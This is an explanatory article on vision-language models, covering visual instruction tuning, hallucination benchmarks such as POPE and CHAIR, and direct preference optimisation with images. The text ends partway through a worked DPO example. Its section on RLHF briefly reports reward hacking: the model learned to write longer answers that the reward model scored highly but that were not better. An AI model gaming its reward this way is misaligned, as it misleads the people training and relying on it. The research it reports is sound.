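# Visual instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation in vision-language models

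## What are vision-language models, and what is being aligned?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can take images and text as input and write text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, answer questions about a scene and operate software from screenshots. Computer vision used to need a separate network for each job, whereas a VLM takes its task from the user's words. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the older arrangement, in which the design of the network fixed the task, so a detector could only return boxes and a segmentation network could only return masks.

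Joining a vision encoder to a language model does not by itself make the model follow instructions, so developers train it further. Visual instruction tuning shows the model an image, an instruction and a good answer, and raises the probability of that answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other.

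Researchers call much of this work "alignment", in two senses. Early in training, it means making the encoder's output compatible with the language model's input. Later, it means making the model's answers fit what people want. A model can be well aligned in both senses and still make systematic errors about images.

### The three parts

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) sorts VLMs into four overlapping families by how they are trained. Most models relevant to instruction tuning and DPO belong to the family that uses pretrained backbones. To build one, a developer takes an existing image encoder and language model and trains a mapping between them, which often costs far less than training both from scratch.

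The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory textbook, a typical encoder cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers in which each one draws on all the others. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced and whose makers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's training pulls an image's vector $z_i$ towards the vector $t_i$ of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch, by minimising

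$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_i,\,t_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\cos$ measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. SigLIP, a common successor, makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each pair. Either way the loss rewards whatever tells one caption from another, and it puts little pressure on the encoder to keep details that captions seldom mention.

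The connector is a small network that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) opened this line of work with LLaVA, whose connector is a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors for the image. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses two layers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-VL, a much larger model family from Alibaba, which also merges each 2 × 2 block of image vectors into one and feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

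The language model processes the image vectors and the user's text as one sequence and generates an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

### One question, followed through

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, gives the example of a photograph of a man and the question "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?" The encoder takes the image at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the connector converts them into vectors of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the vectors for words. The language model then handles both kinds alike. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in the Qwen2.5-VL models, where the patch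 vectors sit in the context like any other token's embedding.

The language model now assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_{<i})$$

Each token $x_i$ depends on the image, the instruction and the preceding tokens. The formula doesn't fix how much weight the image gets. This matters for perceptual bias because the text alone often makes the next word easy to guess.

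After training only LLaVA's connector, before any visual instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues asked it about a man in an image. It answered in a full sentence that he was wearing a yellow shirt. When they added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it answered "Yellow." LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, had already learned to follow instructions in text, and some of that ability carried over to images.

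### The order of training

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets out the usual sequence, in which developers "freeze" some parts (hold their weights fixed) while they train others.

| Stage | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | learns from images, often with captions | does not exist yet | learns from text |
| Connector training | frozen | updated | frozen |
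| Visual instruction tuning | frozen in LLaVA, updated in many later models | updated | updated |
| Preference or reinforcement training | varies | usually updated | updated |

Connector training for the first LLaVA used about 595,000 captioned images. It prompted the model for a brief description of each image, treated the caption as the correct answer, and updated only the matrix $W$. Instruction tuning then updated both $W$ and the language model on 158,000 examples. The whole procedure takes little compute. On eight A100 graphics processors, LLaVA-1.5 took about six hours for the first stage and twenty for the second.

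Qwen3-VL follows the same order at a larger scale, with a long stage added in the middle. Its developers trained the connector on 67 billion tokens, then unfroze every part of the model and trained on roughly 2.1 trillion more. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning on about 1.2 million examples, then text-only distillation from a stronger teacher model, and finally reinforcement learning. By the time such a model reaches instruction tuning, its encoder has already changed a good deal alongside the language model.

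Some developers now introduce images even earlier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on text alone, then training jointly with an encoder that the developers had pretrained separately. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 learned its vision encoder from scratch by predicting the next token. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) presents this as a general shift, arguing that forcing visual signals into an existing language space limits what the model can do. According to the ZAYA1 report, earlier training on images requires far more image-text data and risks instability early on. Academic experiments often still use the older arrangement. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe, with a frozen encoder throughout. Findings from such models may not apply to the largest systems.

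Training makes small changes to each weight to reduce the loss, but the optimiser skips frozen weights. A frozen encoder therefore produces the same vectors from the same pixels after training as before. If it maps two different images to identical vectors, no amount of later training can make the model answer differently about them. Training can still change how the connector and the language model use the vectors, so the model might begin to report a detail it used to omit, provided the vectors already contained it.

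Whether to unfreeze the image encoder is not fully settled. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the evidence for text-writing models mixed, but found that training the encoder greatly improved its own model, which produces vectors for search rather than text. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), a Qwen3-VL model averaged 68.63% on a set of benchmarks when its encoder stayed frozen through three stages of post-training, and 68.22% when two of the stages updated it. This small gap suggests that the choice matters little for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the updated encoder came to represent images differently. *ReinPath* (2026) kept the encoder of its pathology model frozen throughout training, including reinforcement learning.

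The last stage often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method from which DPO was derived. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied it to VLMs in three steps. First, they fine-tuned a model on example answers. Next, they paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score $r$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, the VLM generated answers, and they used reinforcement learning to raise the expected value of $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. The weakness of this method is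 that the VLM can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good. In these experiments, it did so by writing longer answers. DPO uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model.

### Four ways to judge one answer

Instruction adherence is the degree to which an answer satisfies every stated requirement, and it is different from correctness about the image. In the earlier example of the photograph of the man, the user asks for the colour of his shirt in a single word or phrase. "Yellow" follows the instruction and is true. "Blue" also follows the instruction, since it is one word and names a colour for the right garment, but it is false. "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" is true but breaks the instruction.

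Benchmark scores often reflect both how well a model perceives images and how well it answers in the expected form. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on a standard set of short-answer questions, then repeated the training with an added sentence describing the desired answer format. The score on MME, a yes-or-no test of perception, rose from 1197.0 to 1323.8, while the score on GQA, which asks for short open-ended answers about images, fell from 47.0 to 46.8. The second training run added no new images, so the model probably got better at answering in the form MME accepts, not at perceiving images.

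Agreement with human preferences is a third matter. Someone comparing answers might prefer "He has on a bright yellow shirt with the sleeves rolled up" to "Yellow.", although the longer answer ignores the request, and might not notice if the rolled sleeves were invented. Sun and colleagues observed that models trained with RLHF tend to write longer answers, which users and automatic judges may favour but which tend to contain more invented content. Annotators' choices depend heavily on what they are told to look for. Sun and colleagues asked theirs to put honesty about the image first and to consider helpfulness only when choosing between answers free of hallucination.

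Perceptual bias is a systematic preference for one source of evidence about an image over another. It cannot be detected from a single answer, because a model that calls a shirt yellow may be relying on the shirt's pixels or guessing from the rest of the scene. To tell which, an experimenter needs images on which the two sources disagree, such as the same photograph with the shirt recoloured green. Similarly, researchers separate texture from shape with pictures that give one object's outline another object's surface. On ordinary photographs the sources nearly always agree, so a strongly biased model can still follow instructions, answer correctly and please its users.

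Qwen3-VL's training makes much the same distinctions. In its general reinforcement learning, one part of the reward scores adherence to constraints on content, format and length, while another scores helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. The training also includes tasks such as counter-intuitive object counts and difficult clock faces. These are meant to correct "strong but flawed knowledge priors", which the developers say the model acquired during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions.

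### Hallucination and how researchers count it

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Sun and colleagues describe an image of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. When asked the rider's gender, LLaVA said the rider was a woman, and a version fine-tuned on better data said the rider was a man.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which checks captions against the objects known to be in the picture, using 80 everyday categories. It measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image and the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Scores depend on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the prompt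 asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", and the captions grew about 40% longer.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. A model that habitually says yes scores poorly. When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA said yes about 95% of the time and answered 54% of the questions correctly.

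MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects absent from the image. GPT-4 rates each reply against a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents, without access to the image itself. Short or evasive replies can score well.

These counts don't show what causes an error. Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each mistake with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. For a picture of a plate of food, a captioning model produced the phrase "broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Among the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes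 like this one, which could be predicted from the preceding words alone.

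## How does visual instruction tuning work?

Visual instruction tuning uses the ordinary training procedure for language models, so much of the difference between tuned models comes from the data, which consists of triples of image, instruction and answer. When Liu and colleagues set out to build LLaVA, few such triples existed, and writing them by hand was slow. Captioned photographs were plentiful, so they had a text-only language model turn captions into instructions and answers.

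### Instruction data from captions and boxes

The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which people have written several captions for each image and drawn labelled boxes around the objects. Liu and colleagues gave the captions and boxes, but not the images, to a text-only version of GPT-4. For a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of objects, each with four numbers that locate it in the frame. It then generated three kinds of training example.

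| Kind | Examples | What GPT-4 wrote for the garage photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 58,000 | A question about the type of vehicle, with the answer that it is a black SUV |
| Detailed description | 23,000 | A paragraph that places three people around the car |
| Complex reasoning | 77,000 | A question about the challenges these people face, with an answer about fitting everything in |

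The only human writing in this process was a few sample answers of each kind, included in the prompt for GPT-4 to imitate. GPT-4 had to write as if it were looking at the image, and its conversations could include only questions with definite answers. The resulting 158,000 examples cover about 80,000 images.

The weakness is that GPT-4 had access only to what the annotators had recorded. If no caption mentions the colour of a suitcase, GPT-4 must omit the colour or guess it. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, found answers in LLaVA's data that contradict the picture on details such as colour and location. They built a replacement with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V wrote 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions from 110,000 pictures and their boxes.

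Wang and colleagues then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model with their conversations in place of LLaVA's generated data. Its score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images that GPT-4 grades, rose from 35.4 to 40.2. On POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects, its score fell from 85.9 to 85.3, and the 7-billion-parameter version's fell from 85.9 to 84.0. The new data therefore improved the model's open-ended answers but didn't reduce its false claims about which objects are present. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of letting the teacher model see the image, because the new data also contained different questions and came from a different model.

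### Which tokens count

Training joins the system message, the image vectors, the instruction and the answer into one sequence. The loss is the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{image},\, x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights under training and $x_{<i}$ for all the text before token $i$, including the instruction. This is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so making the loss smaller makes the reference answer more likely.

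The earlier example pairs a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt with a question about the shirt's colour and a request to answer in a single word or phrase.

| Part of the sequence | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|
| System message | no |
| 576 image vectors | no |
| Question about the shirt | no |
| Request for a single word or phrase | no |
| "Yellow" | yes |
| Marker that ends the answer | yes |

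Suppose the model gives "Yellow" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker a probability of 0.8. The loss is then $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.92$. If training raises the probability of "Yellow" to 0.9, its contribution to the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.11. The loss includes the end marker so that the model learns when to stop, which matters for any instruction about length. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes every answer but not the questions.

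The tokens outside the sum still affect training. The error on "Yellow" passes back through the language model to the image vectors and then to the connector, which changes how the model uses the picture. This effect is indirect and occurs only to the extent that the answer depends on the picture.

Much of the training signal in a long answer teaches the model phrasing rather than how to use the image. Suppose the question asks what colour shirt the man is wearing, and the reference answer is "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." If each word and the full stop is one token, the loss covers nine tokens, including the end marker. Only "yellow" requires looking at the image. The model can reduce the loss on the other eight from text alone, because the question already mentions the man and the shirt he is wearing.

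The loss also raises the probability of the reference answer whether or not the image vectors support it. A consequence of this appeared in Liu and colleagues' work on LLaVA-1.5. They had suspected that errors in the training descriptions caused the model to hallucinate details, but hallucination fell markedly when they raised the input resolution to 448 × 448 pixels. They argue that a few wrong answers do little harm, but that when many answers mention details too fine for the model to detect, it learns to state details it can't detect. If they are right, even an accurate description can teach the model to hallucinate when the encoder is too coarse to capture what it describes.

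### Two stages with the same loss

LLaVA's connector training and its instruction tuning both minimise this loss, but they use different data and update different sets of weights. Liu and colleagues compare the first stage, which updates only the connector, to training an image tokenizer compatible with a frozen language model. They made one pass over the captions, then three passes over the instruction examples. The second stage used a learning rate a hundred times lower, which suits weights that already work well.

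On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LLaVA scored 90.92% after both stages of training, but 85.81% when Liu and colleagues skipped the first and trained it directly on the science questions. Taking the image vectors from the encoder's last layer, instead of the layer before it, had a smaller effect, lowering the score to 89.96%. This may be because the last layer carries more information about the image as a whole and less about local detail.

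Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the second stage with 90 questions about 30 COCO images. Text-only GPT-4 answered the questions from the images' captions and bounding boxes, then rated LLaVA's answers against its own. Without instruction tuning, LLaVA scored 21.5% of GPT-4's rating. Tuning on conversations alone raised this to 73.8%, and tuning on the full data raised it to 85.1%. Adding the descriptions and reasoning examples helped even on conversational questions, where the score rose from 76.5% to 83.1%.

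These percentages somewhat overstate the method's performance. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, and the judge never saw the images, so a model could score well by writing about the right topics in GPT-4's style. A second test used a more varied set of 24 images, including memes and paintings, with detailed descriptions written by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3% on this test, compared with 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier VLM without visual instruction tuning.

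Visual instruction tuning improved LLaVA's ability to follow a question much more than its ability to combine visual evidence correctly. Asked what was unusual about a photograph of a man ironing clothes at the back of a moving taxi, LLaVA picked out the ironing and explained why it was odd. BLIP-2 replied that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab, which didn't answer the question. But LLaVA also said yes when asked whether a fridge held strawberry-flavoured yogurt, although the fridge held yogurt and strawberries separately. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes handles an image as a loose bag of patches.

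### Short answers and long ones

Other developers started from datasets that researchers had already built for narrower tasks. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, collected 26 of them, covering eleven kinds of task, and wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task. They trained on 13 datasets and kept the other 13 for testing. Since large datasets would otherwise swamp small ones, they drew from dataset $d$, of size $S_d$, with probability

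$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_j \sqrt{S_j}}$$

so that a dataset a hundred times larger than another appears only ten times as often. They also adjusted a few of the weights by hand.

InstructBLIP keeps both the encoder and the language model frozen and trains only its connector, a small network called a Q-Former. The Q-Former has a fixed number of learned query vectors, which gather information from the encoder's output. It also receives the user's instruction, which influences which image features reach the language model. When Dai and colleagues removed this input, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. LLaVA's connector doesn't receive the instruction, so it passes on the same vectors for a given image whatever the user asks.

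InstructBLIP did well on benchmarks with short answers, but it sometimes gave short answers even when asked for detail. When asked whether a scene was unusual and told to explain in detail, it answered "yes". LLaVA wrote good paragraphs but did poorly on benchmarks that required one-word answers. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, which its training data lacked.

Liu and colleagues attributed InstructBLIP's short answers to two causes. Some of its training prompts gave a question and a space for the answer but no desired length, so the model learned to answer briefly whether or not it was asked to. And because the language model was frozen, the Q-Former had to control answer length through the image vectors, and it may be too small to do this. LLaVA-1.5 therefore trains the language model and adds an explicit format request to the short-answer questions. Its 665,000 training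 examples break down as follows.

| Source | Examples | Format request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's generated data | 158,000 | none |
| ShareGPT, text-only conversations with ChatGPT | 40,000 | none |
| VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA and OCRVQA, questions about images | 244,000 | a single word or phrase |
| A-OKVQA, multiple-choice questions | 66,000 | the letter of the option |
| TextCaps, captions for images that contain text | 22,000 | one sentence |
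| RefCOCO and Visual Genome, descriptions of regions | 134,000 | a short description, or the coordinates of a box |

There are fewer distinct questions than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues repeated each A-OKVQA question once for every answer option to make up for the shortage of multiple-choice data.

"Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning" reports scores as changes are added one at a time, which shows the effect of each. Adding VQAv2 alone raised the score on MME, a yes-or-no perception test, from 809.6 to 1197.0, far more than any later step. On MM-Vet, which tests conversation, all the new data, the larger connector and the higher resolution together raised the score only from 25.5 to 31.1. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one then raised it to 36.1. So the academic data mainly helped the model answer academic questions,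 while the quality of its conversation depended heavily on the language model. The largest gain on GQA, from 51.4% to 62.0%, came when GQA's own training questions were added to the data, so it is weak evidence of better perception in general.

LLaVA-1.5 applied some of what it had learned about format to requests it had never seen. VizWiz contains questions about photographs taken by blind people, and some of the photographs are too unclear for the question to be answered. When the prompt told the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, it did so for 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 11.1% without that instruction. The model also answered in other languages, though every training instruction with an image was in English. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the multilingual text conversations from ShareGPT.

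The mixture was also larger than necessary, since a random half of it preserved more than 98% of the full performance. However, the trained model could still get an object's attribute wrong in a long description, even when it could name the attribute correctly if asked directly about the same image. The encoder and connector produce identical vectors in both cases, so the information had reached the language model, which then used it incorrectly.

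### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Nemotron 3.5 Super, a large open model that NVIDIA released in October 2026, still follows LLaVA's outline. Its language model learned from text alone before images were added. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers warmed up the connector, then split supervised fine-tuning into two stages because learning visual and textual skills at once is difficult. Reinforcement learning came next.

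The scale and content are very different, though. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which describes a compressed version of the model, reports about 7.3 million fine-tuning examples containing 54.1 billion tokens, 47.5% of them vision tokens. That is eleven times as many examples as LLaVA-1.5 used, with an average of more than 7,000 tokens each. The visual data covers charts, tables, multi-page documents, video, software interfaces and the location of objects. To restore visual ability after compression, the Bolt developers trained the encoder, connector and language model together on the same data, with more weight on images.

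Qwen3-VL used far fewer examples, about 1.2 million, and one third of them contain no image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes one training pass with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then a second with up to 256,000, which is long enough for whole textbooks and two-hour videos. Qwen3-VL's predecessor used about 2 million examples, half of them text-only, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

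Text-only examples now make up a large share of most mixtures, compared with 6% in LLaVA-1.5. The share was about 40% in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), where the developers wanted to keep visual training from weakening the model's language skills. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more gradual schedule, with nine text examples for each multimodal one over about 190 billion tokens, then equal numbers over 36 billion. LLaVA's mixture is still used within larger ones, such as that of *LoopVL* (2026), where it supplies 0.55 billion of the 16.81 billion fine-tuning tokens.

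Some developers have dropped the images from this stage. Kimi K2.5 was trained on text and images in a constant ratio throughout its earlier training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text alone was then enough to bring out visual reasoning and tool use, while adding human-designed visual examples made the model generalise worse. *Mage-VL* (2026) tested a similar idea, replacing the visual examples with text-only mathematics and code before reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 54.28% on 24 image benchmarks and beat the standard recipe. Visual instruction tuning may thus add less when a model has already seen many images alongside text. LLaVA's ability to follow a format request before any visual instruction tuning also suggests this.

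### What changes inside the language model

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position in the sequence. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers in which image and text representations align. They studied seven VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 32 layers, and the newer LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, which has 36.

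Their first experiments disrupted trained models. In layer skipping, they copied the image vectors unchanged past a range of layers and stopped the text from drawing on the image in those layers. In attention knockout, they only stopped the text from drawing on the image, by setting the attention scores from text positions to image positions to $-\infty$, while the layers continued to process the image vectors. They then measured performance on six benchmarks, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with the image removed from every layer scores 0.

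Skipping the first six layers left the models above 90% of their normal performance. When Palacios and colleagues skipped five layers at a time, performance fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 16 in OneVision-4B. Skipping layers near the start or end had little effect. On language tasks, however, skipping just a few early layers pushed accuracy close to chance. One possible reason is that early layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, which image vectors don't require.

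In OneVision-4B, knockout between about layers 6 and 12 did not hurt performance, but skipping the same layers hurt it badly. Those layers must therefore change the image vectors before the text begins to use them.

To find out what instruction tuning itself changes, Palacios and colleagues compared models before and after it. They gave each model a question with an image, then the same question with a caption in place of the image, and recorded the vector at the last position of each prompt. For every image prompt $i$, they found its nearest neighbour among the other image prompts, then looked up that neighbour's rank $r_i$ by closeness to $i$ among the caption prompts. The measure, $\Delta$, compares the average of these ranks, $\bar{r}$, with half the number of prompts, $N$:

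$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{r}}{N/2}$$

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is 1. If neighbours among the images are also neighbours among the captions, $\Delta$ is close to 0. After tuning, $\Delta$ was low in the middle layers, roughly 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B, where an image and its caption had come to occupy similar places. In OneVision-4B's later layers, caption vectors predicted the arrangement of image vectors better than the reverse, so the text version still carried more information.

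Finally, they repeated the instruction tuning while updating only some of the language model's layers. The scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks, as a percentage of the fully tuned model's score.

| Model and layers tuned | Performance | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 6–16 | 98.9% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all other layers | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| OneVision-4B, layers 8–25 | 100.4% | 75.7% |
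| OneVision-4B, all other layers | 98.0% | 79.0% |

The advantage of the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks where removing the image lowers a model's accuracy more, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across 18 benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the middle layers are just a good place to train for any purpose.

The disruption experiments show that these models need their middle layers to reach normal scores. They are weaker evidence of how much each layer contributes, because skipping and knockout put a model into states that never arose in training, and the disturbance itself may cause part of the damage. The tuning experiment shows that changing the middle layers can recover nearly all of the benefit. It doesn't show that ordinary tuning leaves the outer layers unchanged, or that tuning the outer layers couldn't provide much of the same benefit. Tuning only the outer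 layers of OneVision-4B still gave 98.0%. Every run also trained the connector along with the chosen layers, and the OneVision runs trained the encoder too.

The results also do not show which visual evidence a model uses. If one model recognises a cat by its fur and another by its outline, both could place the image close to a caption that mentions a cat, and the alignment in their middle layers would look the same.

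### Training on the instruction too

Because the standard loss counts only the answer, a model can lower it by guessing from the question whenever the question gives enough away. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, proposed a small change, which is to count the instruction as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{instruction}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{image},\, x_{<i}) \;-\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{image},\, x_{<i})$$

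In the shirt example, the model must now predict the question from the picture. The earlier text doesn't mention a man or a shirt, so the image is the only good source for those words. Zhou and colleagues leave out the parts of an instruction that are unrelated to the image, such as the system message and the request for a single word or phrase. On a small model, training on whole instructions improved the average over eight benchmarks by 6%, and leaving out these parts raised the gain to 11%.

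With LLaVA-1.5-7B and its usual data, the new loss improved results on 16 benchmarks by an average of 5.6% relative to standard tuning, and slowed training by less than 1%. General question answering improved by 0.7%, charts, documents and text in images by 5.6%, and captioning by 11.5%. Most of the captioning gain comes from one dataset, RefCOCO, where the score rose from 29.76 to 42.24. The other four captioning sets improved by about 4% on average. Zhou and colleagues point out that instructions in some text-reading datasets include a transcript of the words in the image, so predicting the instruction gives the model extra practice at reading. For those tasks, the new loss partly amounts to adding more labelled data.

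To check whether the model relied more on the image, they defined a visual contribution,

$$\text{VC} = \log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) - \log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}, \text{instruction})$$

which measures how much more likely the reference answer becomes when the model receives the real image instead of random noise. In a model with a language component of half a billion parameters, VC was 9% higher after training with the new loss. Hallucination fell modestly on most tests. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with at least one invented object went from 48.6% to 46.2%, and accuracy on the hardest version of POPE from 85.17% to 85.60%. On MMHal-Bench the hallucination rate dropped further, from 68% to 53%, but that test has only 96 questions, and the model's score on its counting questions got worse.

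The new loss is still computed only on text. *DV-SFT* (2026) also gives the image tokens their own training targets. The encoder was frozen in its experiments, so any improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses the encoder's unchanged image vectors.

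## How does direct preference optimisation work with images?

Visual instruction tuning raises the probability of one good answer but gives the model no example of a bad one, so a plausible falsehood can stay almost as likely as the truth. DPO trains the model on preference pairs, each containing a chosen answer and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed the method for text-only language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the RLHF objective and found that training directly on the pairs leads, in theory, to the same solution, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

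### From preferences to a loss

Let $v$ be the image, $x$ the prompt, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected answers. The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r$. A person then prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{r(v,x,y_c)}}{e^{r(v,x,y_c)} + e^{r(v,x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(v,x,y_c) - r(v,x,y_r)\big)$$

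Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

RLHF estimates $r$ with a separate network, then looks for the model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(v,x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

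Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty keeps $p$ close to the answers on which the reward estimate is reliable. It also stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y \mid v,x) = \frac{1}{Z(v,x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)\, e^{r(v,x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(v,x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, write the KL term as the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ and divide the whole objective by $-\beta$. The task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) - \log Z(v,x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $p$ and $p^*$ are identical.

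The ideal model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the same change requires an extra 0.5 of reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

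$$r(v,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)} + \beta \log Z(v,x)$$

Both answers in a pair share the same image and prompt, so $\beta \log Z(v,x)$ is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model under training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

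$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid v,x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid v,x)}\right)$$

The original version of direct preference optimisation has no image input $v$. Developers of VLMs add the image to every conditional probability, and the derivation is otherwise unchanged. This doesn't force the model to use the image, though. If the model can distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one by wording alone, it can lower the loss without using the image.

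DPO takes little computation because each pair needs only four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model, and the model generates nothing during training. Its equivalence with RLHF applies to the best possible solution when people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so with a limited set of pairs the two methods can produce different models.

### One pair in numbers

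Suppose the chosen answer gives the right colour for a man's shirt, the rejected answer gives a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −19 | −21 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
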